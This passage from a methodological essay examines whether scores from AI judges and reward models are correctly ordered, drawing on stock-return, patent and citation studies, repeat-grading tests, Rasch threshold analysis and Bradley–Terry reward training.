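Researchers have compared model-produced scores with stock returns, patent citations and paper citations, none of which the models controlled. The most useful studies report the average outcome for each group of scores, so readers can check the order at each step. Others report only a correlation or the return of the top group, which doesn't show where on the scale the order holds.

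### A rising profile with a flat step

The clearest rising profile comes from *Cross-Stock Predictability via LLM-Augmented Semantic Networks*, which sorted large American stocks into fifths from 2011 to 2019.

| Fifth, by score | Annual return | Change from the fifth below |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 11.77% | – |
| Second | 13.58% | +1.81 points |
| Third | 13.59% | +0.01 points |
| Fourth | 15.88% | +2.29 points |
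| Highest | 16.43% | +0.55 points |

The researchers call this pattern monotonic but report no test of the individual steps. The difference between the two ends is significant, with a z of 2.3, which implies an SE of about 2 points. The second step is a rise of 0.01 points, which could pass its own test only if its SE were below 0.006 points. The safe rule therefore can't confirm strict order here, though Patton and Timmermann's more lenient test probably would.

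The language model also had a small part in these scores. It used extracts from two companies' annual reports to label their relationship, for example as competitors or as supplier and customer. A formula, not the model, then scored each stock by how far its price had drifted from the prices of linked companies. When the researchers linked companies at random instead, the top-minus-bottom spread was still 4.52 points, compared with 4.67 with the model's labels, though the returns were more erratic and the spread was no longer significant. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from the price formula.

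### Profiles that rise and then fall

In *Quant-Arena*, where six of nine models produced a hump, the scores came from programs the models wrote, not from a rubric. Each program scored 3,042 Chinese stocks every day from market records. A model could try up to five versions on data from 2022 and 2023, and the benchmark then ran one frozen version on 2024 data. The results therefore show how well models design a scoring formula, but provide little evidence about whether the models' own judgments are ordered.

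For the six models with a hump, the tenth of stocks with the highest return earned 0.24% to 0.33% a day, but the top-minus-bottom spread was only between −0.105 and +0.047 percentage points, so a test comparing just the top and bottom tenths would have found almost nothing. The profiles of GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra rose, with spreads of 0.286 and 0.387 percentage points a day, and GPT-6 Sol's was flat. Astra's program scored stocks only when the market had recently been rising, and held cash on 75% of trading days. Its profile therefore covers fewer and more favourable days than Terra's, so their spreads aren't comparable.

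Four of the six models with a hump also had a positive average rank correlation between scores and returns. This is odd, because a profile that peaks in the second or third tenth falls over most of its length. It probably happens because large gains affect averages much more than ranks. Suppose four of five low-scored stocks lose 1% and the fifth gains 10%, while five high-scored stocks gain 0.5% each. The high-scored stock does better in 80% of pairs, but the low-scored group has the higher average, 1.2% against 0.5%. Investors earn the average, so the humps matter more to them than the correlations.

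Across 38 runs of the nine models at different levels of reasoning effort, a run's average rank correlation hardly predicted its annual return (the rank correlation between the two was 0.09). The humps explain part of this, since each portfolio targeted only the 75 highest-scored stocks, about 2.5% of the total. Trading costs and idle cash also weaken the link between ranking skill and profit. In 35 of the runs, less than half of the money was in stocks on average. Only one run beat the market average of 17.1%, by 1.4 points.

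The humps call for some caution because the six programs scored the same stocks over the same year, so they aren't six independent findings. The rising profiles call for more caution because the researchers drew each one from the model's run with the best total score, and 2024 results make up 70% of that score. Choosing runs this way tends to make the 2024 profiles look better than they otherwise would.

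### Ratings that work only at the top

Earlier work on stock ratings often counted exact matches. *AI in Investment Analysis* (2024) scored a rating as correct if the stock's later return fell in the matching quantile, or slice, of all companies' returns. This method ignores order, because a top rating counts as equally wrong whether the stock lands just below the top slice or at the very bottom.

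In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) sorted stocks by a language model's ratings. For each trading day from April 2025 to January 2026, a leading American model searched the web and rated about 1,000 large American stocks from −5 (strong sell) to +5 (strong buy). Chen and Pu collected the ratings before the market opened, so the returns couldn't have influenced them.

The researchers ranked the stocks by rating each day, divided them into 50 groups of about 20, and calculated each group's alpha. Alpha is the return not explained by the group's exposure to the market and five other known factors. The top group's alpha was clearly positive, but alpha fell to about zero by the fifth or sixth group. It showed no pattern across roughly 40 groups in the middle, and in the bottom groups it was no different from zero. The size of the top group's alpha is uncertain because the draft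 gives 0.184% a day in its text and 0.334% in its tables. Both figures are statistically significant.

The ratings helped to pick about a tenth of the stocks and did little for the rest, but neither of the two usual summaries shows this. The correlation between rating and return over all stocks and days was 0.00, which makes the ratings look worthless. The top-minus-bottom alpha was 0.463% a day in the tables, with a z of 2.7, which makes them look as if they rank the whole market.

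The middle may be flat because the ratings there are so close together. Half the ratings lay between −0.5 and 1.2, so about 25 groups shared a range of 1.7 points, and neighbouring groups differed by only about 0.07. The ratings also varied when the researchers repeated the same question. In a test on 30 stocks, single ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with the average of many repeats. With that much noise, groups so close together would look alike even if the model's average ratings were well ordered.

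Crowding can't explain the failure at the bottom, where the ratings were spread out again. Chen and Pu suggest, but did not test, that good news is usually clear, while companies obscure bad news and social media adds noise to it.

Their groups also depend on each day's ranking, so a stock rated 2 could be near the top on one day and well below it on another. The study shows that the day's best-rated stocks did well, but not whether a stock rated 4 does better than one rated 3.

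### When tie-breaking decides the return

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Language-Model Stock Rankings to Testable Economic Rules*, also had language models score stocks directly. For each month in six years of past data, they gave four OpenAI models nine facts about every stock in a Chinese index, such as its recent performance and its price relative to earnings, all expressed as percentiles. The models scored each stock from 0 to 1, and the researchers simulated buying the top fifth. The prompts contained no names or dates, which made it harder for the models to recall how the stocks had performed.

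When scoring about 500 stocks at once, the models often gave equal scores to stocks on both sides of the cut-off for the top fifth. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 62 of 72 months, Terra in 60, Astra in 31 and Sol in 18. In four months Luna gave every stock the same score, so the tie-breaking rule determined the whole portfolio. Ties at the cut-off were rare in an index of 50 stocks. A score with two decimals has only 101 possible values, so some crowding is likely with 500 stocks.

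Wu and colleagues then kept the scores fixed and broke the ties in 50 different ways. Luna's annual return ranged from 10.09% to 12.34%, and Terra's from 5.34% to 7.50%. A portfolio based on the plain average of the nine percentiles returned 10.39%, so the order of tied stocks alone could determine whether Luna beat this simple rule. None of the 12 comparisons between a model and the simple rule was statistically significant. Market luck caused more uncertainty than tie-breaking, but tie-breaking is easier to deal with because anyone can repeat the calculation with several random orders and report the range.

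When each model scored the 50-stock index five times, the average rank correlation between runs was between 0.89 and 0.99, so the ties didn't come from generally erratic scoring. A fixed weighted average of the nine inputs matched the rankings almost as closely as the runs matched each other. The models were applying a steady formula, but it isn't clear that the formula ordered stocks by return, because the main results cover only the top-scoring fifth. That fifth could have the same return whether returns rose steadily with score, rose and then fell, or were high in only one group.

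### Biotechnology papers and patents

*Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (Tao, Thelwall and colleagues, 2026) used 107,615 biotechnology papers published between 1980 and 2015 to test models' scores against the number of patents that later cited each paper. GPT-5-mini, the model with the most consistent results, scored papers in three ways: it estimated their technological impact after ten years from 0 to 100, estimated their overall impact on the same scale, and graded five features, such as how easily someone could put the findings into practice, from 0 to 5.

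Tao and colleagues divided each kind of score into 20 bins and plotted the average patent citations per bin, on a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Citations generally rose with the score. The relationship was strongest for the ten-year estimate. For the five-feature score, citations were nearly flat across the middle bins and rose toward the top. All three scores were worse at ranking papers within the highest bin than elsewhere, so they could find promising papers but not reliably pick the best of them. The researchers judged the plots by eye and reported no test of the 19 steps between adjacent bins.

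The way Tao and colleagues chose papers could also distort the profile. They took every paper with at least one patent citation, but only 20,000 of the 463,573 with none. Sampling by outcome like this biases a bin's average, although sampling by score would not. Suppose 10% of the papers in one bin and 30% in another have patent citations. If the sample keeps only one in 23 of the uncited papers, the shares become about 72% and 91%. The bins stay in the same order, but the second share is now only about 1.3 times the first instead of three times. Tao and colleagues correct for this with weights when they calculate correlations, but describe no such weights for the bins.

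Part of the profile probably reflects differences between fields. Across fields, average scores and average patent citations had a rank correlation of 0.895. Within fields, the correlation between papers' scores and their citations was lower, ranging from 0.494 in pharmacology to 0.059 in business and management. As with easy and hard prompts, a pooled profile can rise because the model gives higher scores to papers in fields that produce more patents.

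GPT-5-mini may also have had information about some of the outcomes. It was given the titles and author names for papers at least ten years old, and its training data probably included later writing about the successful ones. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish an ability to forecast. A fair test must keep the outcomes from the judge and the grades from whoever records the outcomes.

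Patent citations are an imperfect outcome too. Inventors and patent examiners add them for many reasons, few patents make money, and some fields patent much more than others. One essay in the sample, about the seventeenth-century microscopist Leeuwenhoek, has ten patent citations, though it describes no usable technology.

### Reviews and later citations

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, largely avoid the problem of hindsight. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, assess papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. For 126 of the papers, they compared the model's assessments with the citations the papers received over 17 months.

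The average score from human reviewers had a rank correlation of 0.568 with citations. Of five ways of using the model, scoring papers in groups of five did best, at 0.380. Comparing papers in pairs and converting the results to ratings, as in chess, reached 0.308, and grading each paper separately from 1 to 10 reached 0.238. Separate grading also left 87 of the 232 papers in the full study tied for the highest grade, so nobody could have used it to pick a top 20.

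Reviewers' scores partly cause the citations they predict, because they help decide which papers the conference accepts, and acceptance brings readers. The model's scores lack this advantage. The correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.430 among accepted papers alone and 0.408 among rejected papers, so reviewers could still order papers when acceptance was not a factor.

Among accepted papers, four of the five model methods had correlations between −0.08 and 0.10, none of them significant. This suggests that these four can separate likely accepts from likely rejects but can't rank the good papers. But with only 74 accepted papers, an observed correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true one of about 0.3. The fifth method, scoring in groups, had a correlation of 0.330 and was the only one that clearly added information about citations beyond the human scores. Huang and Zhou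 present this as something to test further.

All 126 papers had at least one citation and a DOI (a permanent identifier for published work), so the sample leaves out papers that were never cited. If the model gives low grades to many of those papers, the correlation over all submissions could be higher.

An earlier study, *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025), found the opposite ranking of humans and models. It had nine models review full papers and compared their scores with citations over five years. The correlation was 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.14 for human reviewers. Reading the full text may have helped the model, but the papers were also at least five years old, so it could have learned during training which ones became well known.

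The same study also used a disruption index, which is high when later work cites a paper without also citing the earlier work that paper built on. The scores from gpt-oss-120b had a correlation of −0.21 with this index. An outcome profile of these scores would therefore tend to rise if the outcome were citations and fall if it were disruption. Akella and colleagues note that citations may reward incremental work in busy fields over original work that takes longer to gain recognition.

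They also tried to use the model's scores to identify papers among the 5% most cited in their field. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of such papers found with the share of selected papers that qualify. With a pass mark of 8, the F1 score of gpt-oss-120b fell to about 0.15. This could mean that the model rarely gives a score of 8 or above, rather than that its top scores are out of order. If every paper it scored that high had qualified, an F1 of 0.15 would mean that it found only 8% of the qualifying papers.

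### Research ideas and the papers that followed

Citations are harder to use for ideas that nobody has carried out, so Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, checked whether similar work appeared later. Llama 3.3 70B produced 200 research ideas about AI, 100 of them with the help of a search tool limited to papers from before June 2023. A second model, Qwen3-32B, graded each idea from 1 to 10 on four qualities. Jiang then compared every idea with 27,589 papers published from June 2023 to December 2025.

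An idea gets a score of zero if no later paper is similar enough to it. Otherwise it gets the highest impact score among its matches, where

impact = 0.6 × citations (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a top conference.

| Judged quality | Correlation with later impact, ideas with search | Correlation with later impact, ideas without search |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.291 | −0.140 |
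| Feasibility | +0.252 | +0.006 |
| Expected impact | −0.225 | −0.150 |
| Overall | −0.075 | −0.124 |

Tested individually, the first three correlations for ideas with search are significant, and none of those for ideas without search are. After Holm's correction for all eight tests, only the correlation for novelty (−0.291) remains significant. Jiang concludes that models overrate ideas that merely sound novel.

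That conclusion is plausible, but the way the outcome is measured makes a negative correlation more likely. An idea scores well only if it resembles work that others soon published, and a very novel idea is less likely to. Jiang accepts that the measure may undervalue revolutionary ideas. The judge could add to the effect, since Qwen3-32B is a model from 2025 and may have seen many of the later papers in training. It would then rate ideas that resemble those papers as less novel. The model that wrote the ideas may also have seen some of these papers, since its training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period they came from.

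Citations also contribute less to the impact score than the formula suggests. The median score of the ideas with search was 0.403, which could be 0.4 for a top conference and 0.003 for citations. For many ideas, the score depends mostly on whether they matched at least one paper from a top conference. Whether they match depends on a similarity threshold. At a threshold of 0.93, the ideas with search scored on average 1.1 times as high as the others, and at 0.965 they scored 3.8 times as high.

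Even with a perfect measure of outcomes, these correlations wouldn't show where on the scale the grades are wrong. A correlation of −0.29 could mean that later impact falls steadily as judged novelty rises, or that only the ideas with the highest novelty grades do badly. In the second case, a user could ignore differences at the top of the scale and still use the rest.

### Where the order held

| Study | Score | Outcome | What happened along the scale |
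|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | A model's estimate, 0 to 100 | Patent citations | Generally rose, with weaker ranking inside the top bin |
| *Cross-Stock Predictability via LLM-Augmented Semantic Networks* | A formula that uses a model's labels | Returns | Rose over five groups, with one flat step |
| *Quant-Arena* | Formulas written by models | Returns | Fell toward the top for six of nine models |
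| Chen and Pu | A model's rating, −5 to +5 | Alpha | Positive in the top few groups, flat elsewhere |
| Wu and colleagues | A model's score, 0 to 1 | Returns | Unknown, since the results cover only the top fifth |
| Huang and Zhou | Several methods, including grades from 1 to 10 | Citations | Unknown, since the results are correlations |
| Akella and colleagues | A model's review score | Citations and disruption | Unknown, since the results are correlations and pass marks |
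| Jiang | A model's grades, 1 to 10 | Similar later papers | Unknown, since the results are correlations |

The order breaks down at different points on the scale in different tests. The top of the scale was the worst part for most of the trading programs but the only useful part of the daily stock ratings. Finding out whether a judge is more reliable at the extremes or in the middle therefore requires checking the outcomes for each tier.

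None of these studies tests every step of an outcome profile, and nobody appears to have published such a test for grades given on a rubric. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' test on graded economics papers doesn't count, for the reasons given earlier.

For stocks, noise makes a full test very demanding. The sample-size formula for pass rates also works for returns if the variance of the returns replaces p(1 − p). Daily returns in Chen and Pu's data have an SD of about 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points a day between two adjacent tiers, one would need

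7.85 × (3² + 3²) / 0.1² ≈ 14,000 ratings in each tier.

The 156,000 ratings are enough to detect a step of 0.1 points a day between neighbouring grades, but that is about 25 points a year, far more than one would expect. Detecting a step of 0.01 points a day would take about 1.4 million ratings per tier, and more because stocks move together. Programs with hidden tests are a much better place to start, since a few thousand answers per grade can be enough.

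## Check neighbouring grades when no outcome is available

Some graded work has no outcome yet, and some never will. Two checks need only the grades. One is to have the judge grade the same items again and see which grades it repeats. The other is to fit a statistical model to the grades of several judges, which separates the quality of each item from the strictness of each judge. Either check can reveal a problem with a particular grade, but neither can prove that the grades are in the right order.

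### Grade the same items again

Suppose the judge of the 2,000 programs grades two of them ten times each, without seeing its earlier grades. Program A gets seven 4s and three 5s, and program B gets four 4s and six 5s, so their averages are 4.3 and 4.6. If these shares are the true probabilities, grading each program once puts B ahead 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6) and A ahead 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4). They tie the other 46% of the time.

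Now suppose a batch contains 1,000 programs like A and 1,000 like B, and the judge grades the whole batch twice.

| First grade | Programs like A | Programs like B | Total | Graded 5 the second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 700 | 400 | 1,100 | 450 (41%) |
| 5 | 300 | 600 | 900 | 450 (50%) |

The last column tests the boundary between the two grades. If the judge could reliably tell 4s from 5s, programs first graded 5 would get a 5 when graded again far more often than programs first graded 4. Here the difference is only nine percentage points. If it were zero, and these programs never got any other grade, every program would have the same chance of a 5. The first grade would then be pure luck, and the true spread in outcomes between the two tiers would also have to be zero.

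Overlap like this also makes an outcome test harder. If programs like B pass the hidden tests 70% of the time and programs like A 60%, then programs graded 5 pass 66.7% of the time and programs graded 4 pass 63.6%. The real difference of ten points shrinks to about three, which takes about eleven times as many programs to detect. Averaging many gradings of each program mostly fixes this. With 20 gradings each, B would have a higher average grade than A about 97% of the time.

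### How repeatable judges are

The results of published repeat tests vary widely with the judge and the task. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model predicted fans' ratings of an experience from their written comments. Over three runs on 11,020 sets of comments, it gave the same score every time for 80.9% of them, and 99.9% of pairs of scores were within one point of each other.

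A judge can often repeat its exact scores and still rank similar items differently from run to run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a test with 39 tables and eight attempts at reproducing each one. A judge scored all 312 attempts three times and gave 68.6% of them the same score each time. Yet the same attempt or attempts came top in all three runs for only 41% of the tables. Kendall's W, which is 1 when every run gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings have nothing in common, averaged only 0.36 within tables. Someone who wants to pick the best of several attempts at the same task should therefore measure repeatability among those attempts.

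*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied closely matched answers to 29 questions. Two inexpensive OpenAI judges compared each pair of answers 50 times and scored each answer separately 50 times. The separate scores averaged above 9 out of 10 for both sets of answers, and the average gap within a pair was at most 0.36 points. In the direct comparisons, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Some of these reversals probably occurred because the order of the two answers varied. A majority vote needed 11 comparisons to match the 50-comparison verdict 95% of the time.

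Repeatability can also differ between criteria in the same rubric. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight judges grade news summaries three times on four criteria, using a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the judges were fairly consistent with themselves on coherence and factual consistency, but all three were inconsistent on fluency. A judge may therefore separate a 4 from a 5 reliably on one criterion but not on another.

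### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

Repeatable grades aren't necessarily correct, since a judge that graded programs by counting their lines, or that had 4 and 5 the wrong way round, would give each program the same grade every time. The model that predicted the fans' ratings was highly repeatable but agreed with the correct rating only 67% of the time. The nine-point difference in the table of programs like A and B shows that something about the programs affects their chance of a 5, but that could be length or tidiness as easily as quality.

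The same is true of agreement between judges. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs. But its agreement with a second judge was only 0.627 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement. When two repeatable judges disagree on an item, at least one of them must be wrong.

A user can easily make a judge repeatable without improving it. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, but the user can switch this sampling off so that the model always picks the most likely word. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on judges that decide whether a summary contradicts its article. Qwen 3 had a balanced accuracy of 79.4% in an average single run, 79.2% with sampling off and 80.6% with a majority vote over three runs. The other two judges showed the same pattern. Switching sampling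 off hid each judge's uncertainty, while voting over several runs used it to gain some accuracy.

A repeat test should therefore leave sampling on and also vary details that ought not to matter, such as the wording of the prompt. When Yagubyan replaced the judge's prompt with another of the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

A good result may not hold after the judge is upgraded. Sunkavalli found that moving to a newer version from the same model family shifted a judge's essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five shifts in the study. Averaging many gradings doesn't correct such a shift, because it only makes the biased score more stable.

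### The many-facet Rasch model

The second check comes from educational testing, where examiners differ in strictness. It uses the many-facet Rasch model, which explains each grade by the quality of the item, the difficulty of the criterion, the severity of the judge, and a threshold for each step up the scale.

The model works with odds. If a judge has a 40% chance of giving an answer a 4 and a 20% chance of giving it a 3, the odds of a 4 against a 3 are 2. The logarithm of the odds is zero when the two grades are equally likely, positive when the higher one is likelier and negative when the lower one is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write the model as

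ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability of grade k, θ is the item's quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty, α is the judge's severity, and τₖ is the threshold between grades k − 1 and k. The last four are all measured in logits, the unit of log-odds.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.3 and the judge has a severity of 0.2. Subtracting the difficulty and severity from the quality leaves 1.0. If the four thresholds of a five-grade scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the log-odds of each grade against the one below are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The probabilities are then about 0.5% for a 1, 6% for a 2, 26% for a 3, 42% for a 4 and 26% for a 5. If the judge were one logit more severe, the most likely grade for the same answer would be a 3.

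Software finds the values that best reproduce all the observed grades. This works only if the grades overlap, for example when several judges grade the same answers on several criteria. If each answer had one grade from one judge, it would be impossible to tell whether a high grade came from a good answer or a lenient judge.

A threshold is the level of quality at which two neighbouring grades are equally likely, for a criterion and judge that are both at zero. When the thresholds rise from each pair of grades to the next, every grade is the most likely over some range of quality. In the example, a 4 is the most likely grade between 0.5 and 1.5. When the thresholds are out of order, at least one grade is never the most likely, whatever the quality of the answer.

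### Linacre's guidelines

*Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds* (Linacre, 1997) gives rules of thumb for deciding whether a rating scale works.

| What to check | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Count | At least 10 observations of each grade |
| Average measure | Rises from each grade to the next |
| Outfit (how surprising the grades are) | Below 2.0, where 1.0 is expected |
| Thresholds | Rise from each step to the next |
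| Distance between thresholds | At least 1.4 logits and less than 5 |

The average measure of a grade is the average estimated quality of the items that received it, adjusted for the criterion's difficulty. It is like an outcome profile, but uses estimated quality instead of the outcome. Linacre rates average measures that rise with the grade as essential for describing a set of grades, and rising thresholds as only helpful for predicting how the scale will work next time.

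If thresholds are far enough apart, the scale is equivalent to a series of separate yes-or-no questions. The required gap is 1.4 logits for a three-grade scale and gets smaller as grades are added. By Linacre's formula, the four thresholds of a five-grade scale need gaps of about 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 logits. If a gap exceeds 5 logits, the grade between the two thresholds covers so wide a range that it gives little information about the items in the middle of it.

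In an old set of creativity ratings on a nine-point scale, grade 6 failed this check and appeared to mean worse work than grade 5. The items rated 6 had an average measure of −0.46, below the −0.04 of the items rated 5, and the outfit for grade 6 was 4.1. However, the raters had given only six 6s, too few by Linacre's guideline to rule out luck.

Ten observations are a bare minimum. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had a language model answer a digital skills survey as 1,300 invented Koreans. On seven questions about mobile devices, it chose the lowest of four answers 27 times out of 9,100 (0.3%), while real people chose it 13.7% of the time. The lowest threshold came out at an absurd −14.7 logits. On seven questions about computers, it chose the lowest answer 16 times, and the software failed to converge on an estimate.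 A judge that almost never gives a 1 will cause the same problems.

### When the two checks disagree

Average measures and thresholds can lead to opposite conclusions about whether grades are ordered. David Andrich, who developed the rating-scale form of the model, gives an example in *Category Ordering and their Utility* (Andrich, 1996).

| Grade | Average measure | Threshold from the grade below | Share of responses |
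|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | – | 32% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 16% |

The average measures rise at every step, so higher grades go with higher estimated levels. But the second threshold is below the first, and the fourth is below the third. Under the formula, these thresholds mean that 2 and 4 are never the most likely grades. As the level rises, the most likely grade changes from 1 straight to 3 at −0.35, and from 3 straight to 5 at +0.35. At −0.35, grades 1 and 3 each have a 32% chance and grade 2 has a 19% chance.

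Andrich takes this as evidence that the scale doesn't work as intended. If people can't tell grade 3 from grade 2, there is no boundary between them, and the estimated threshold comes out too low. He concludes that only three of the five grades are working, and that 2 belongs with 3 and 4 with 5. *Investigating the Functioning of Rating Scales With Rasch Models* (2024) applies this reading to an 8-point questionnaire and a 10-point one, finds disordered thresholds in both, and recommends testing long scales before trusting them.

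Linacre disagrees. Suppose about 100 people work in a building, and somebody records every ten minutes whether it holds fewer than 100 people, exactly 100 or more than 100. The middle category is in the right place, but it will rarely occur, so the thresholds will be out of order. The same could happen with a rubric that defines a 4 very narrowly, say as "correct except for one misspelled variable name".

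Linacre supports this with an experiment in *Category Disordering (disordered categories) vs. Threshold Disordering (disordered thresholds)* (Linacre, 1999), using patient records graded on a seven-level scale of how well people function. Linacre first swapped the numbers of levels 1 and 2, which put these two grades in the wrong order. The thresholds still rose throughout, but the average measures of the two levels were out of order (−1.97, then −2.18). Linacre then restored the correct numbering and deleted every second observation of level 2. This time the first two thresholds were out of order (−1.49, then −2.33), while the average measures rose at every step. At least in these data, checking the thresholds would have given the wrong answer about the order of the grades both times.

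Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, reach the same conclusion from the mathematics. In the formula, one more logit of quality adds one logit to the log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring grades, whatever the value of τₖ. So if the data fit the model, better items always tend toward higher grades, and the thresholds only determine how common each grade is at a given level of quality.

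One problem with that argument is that the model assumes the order that people want to test. García-Pérez (2017), in *An analysis of (dis)ordered categories, thresholds, and crossings*, points out that the parameters of such a model can never contradict the order it assumes. Only a model that assumes no order can establish one, and these models often give spurious results. A health survey in seventeen countries, *Measuring Comprehensive, General Health Literacy in the General Adult Population*, shows how this might happen. In the Portuguese data, a model without an assumed order put the answers out of order for every question. But at least two thirds of the Portuguese had answered "easy" to every question, which left little data on the other answers. *Method of successive dichotomizations* proposes changing the model so that thresholds always come out in order, but then the thresholds can't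 reveal a problem.

Andrich stresses that thresholds don't depend on how many people are at each level. A set with few mediocre programs would get few 3s, but that alone wouldn't put the thresholds out of order. Disorder means that the judge seldom gives the middle grade even to programs of middling quality.

Disordered thresholds show that a judge skips a grade, which is worth knowing before relying on that grade. But on balance, Linacre and Adams et al. seem right that they don't show that the grades are misordered. The average measures and fit statistics are better evidence about order.

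### Nine models and ten questions about hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol applied this analysis to language models. They used social media comments that people had rated on ten questions. The questions run from mild to extreme. The first asks about the comment's sentiment, and later ones ask whether it insults or dehumanizes a group, or calls for violence or genocide against it. Nine questions have five possible answers and one has three. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each rated 5,990 comments once.

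| Question | Thresholds from the nine models |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, Respect, Humiliate, Attack/Defend | In order |
| Insult, Status | One step out of order |
| Dehumanize, Violence, Genocide | No overall order |

Agreement among the models gave little sign of this. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758 for Violence and 0.723 for Dehumanize, both higher than among human raters (0.697 and 0.553). Only Genocide looked doubtful, at 0.547. The alphas come from a separate set of 70 comments, so the data are not quite the same, but both results could hold if all the models answered "strongly disagree" for most comments and "strongly agree" for the rest. They would then agree very well while hardly using the three answers in between.

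This could mean that the middle grades are narrow. A comment usually either calls for violence or doesn't, so "neither disagree nor agree" seldom fits. Or the models may be unable to tell the five answers apart. Average measures would help to decide between these explanations, but Sachdeva and Boudol report only the thresholds. They take Andrich's view that the answers need merging. The problem may lie in the questions as much as in the models, because the human ratings needed merging too. The version that worked best for people reduced Dehumanize, Violence and Genocide to two answers each.

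On a scale fitted to human ratings, all nine models were more inclined than the median person to mark comments as hateful. More capable models were closer to people, and severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index across 33 models. Severity also depended on the order of the questions, which shouldn't matter. Asking the ten questions in reverse made most models less inclined to choose the more hateful answer. The effect was significant for four of them, and the largest shift, for GPT-OSS 120B, changed the odds by a factor of 1.84.

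One severity figure per model was not enough either. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a separate adjustment for each combination of model and targeted group, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were significant. For example, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. Similarly, a judge of programs might grade Python more strictly than Java, so that a 4 would mean something different in each language.

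### Shared errors stay hidden

This approach has no measure of quality except the grades, so even random grades can pass the test of average measures. Suppose two judges grade answers at random from 1 to 5, and we estimate each answer's quality as the mean of its two grades. The second judge's grades will average 3 whatever the first judge gives, so the estimates for answers the first judge graded 4 will average (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5, and those for answers it graded 5 will average 4. The average measure rises with the grade because each grade is part of the estimate it is compared with.

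This artefact is small when each item has many grades, as with nine models and ten questions. With two or three judges, it is safer to estimate each item's quality from only the other judges' grades.

Leaving out a judge's own grades doesn't help when the judges make the same mistakes. If every judge adds a grade to long answers, the model, which has no term for length, will treat length as quality. The average measures will still rise, the thresholds may be in order, and nothing will look surprising. This is a realistic worry because AI models' errors tend to be alike, as with the panel of nine judges mentioned earlier.

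Two comments in Sachdeva and Boudol's data show what shared errors might look like. One described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people said it called for genocide, compared with 11% of models. The other told an immigrant to learn the language, and 65.2% of people but only 22.2% of models found it dehumanizing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the extreme questions more literally. The models may have been right, but an analysis of their ratings alone would have taken their majority view as the truth and missed the disagreement with people.

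*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap. Seventeen small open-weight models graded 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to these grades and another to the grades of eight people. Together, the judges used all five grades. But the fitting forced the thresholds to be in order, so the study can't show whether the judges skip any.

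The judges' grades separated good summaries from bad ones very consistently, with a reliability of 0.948 for the estimated qualities, compared with 0.859 for the human grades. Yet the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.371. Some of the disagreement came from weak judges and inexpert people, because the correlation rose to 0.688 with only the seven largest models and the three expert raters. From the judges' grades alone, the scale would have appeared to work almost perfectly.

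## Check the scores of reward models

A reward model trained on pairs of answers has no written scale like the one an AI judge uses, so testers have to group its scores into tiers before testing their order. They also have to keep testing during training, because training changes which answers the reward model scores.

### What training on pairs leaves open

Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of which people preferred. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the scores r of answers A and B into a probability that people prefer A:

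P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores 2.1 and B scores 0.6, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that A is preferred to B is 82%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −ln P over the pairs, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference.

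Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

Suppose the answers to one prompt score 2.1 and 0.6, and the answers to another score 1.8 and −0.2. Adding 1 to both scores on the second prompt gives 2.8 and 0.8. These fit the recorded preferences equally well, but the better answer to the second prompt now scores higher than the better answer to the first. So a score of 2.1 on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean a better answer than a score of 1.8 on another.

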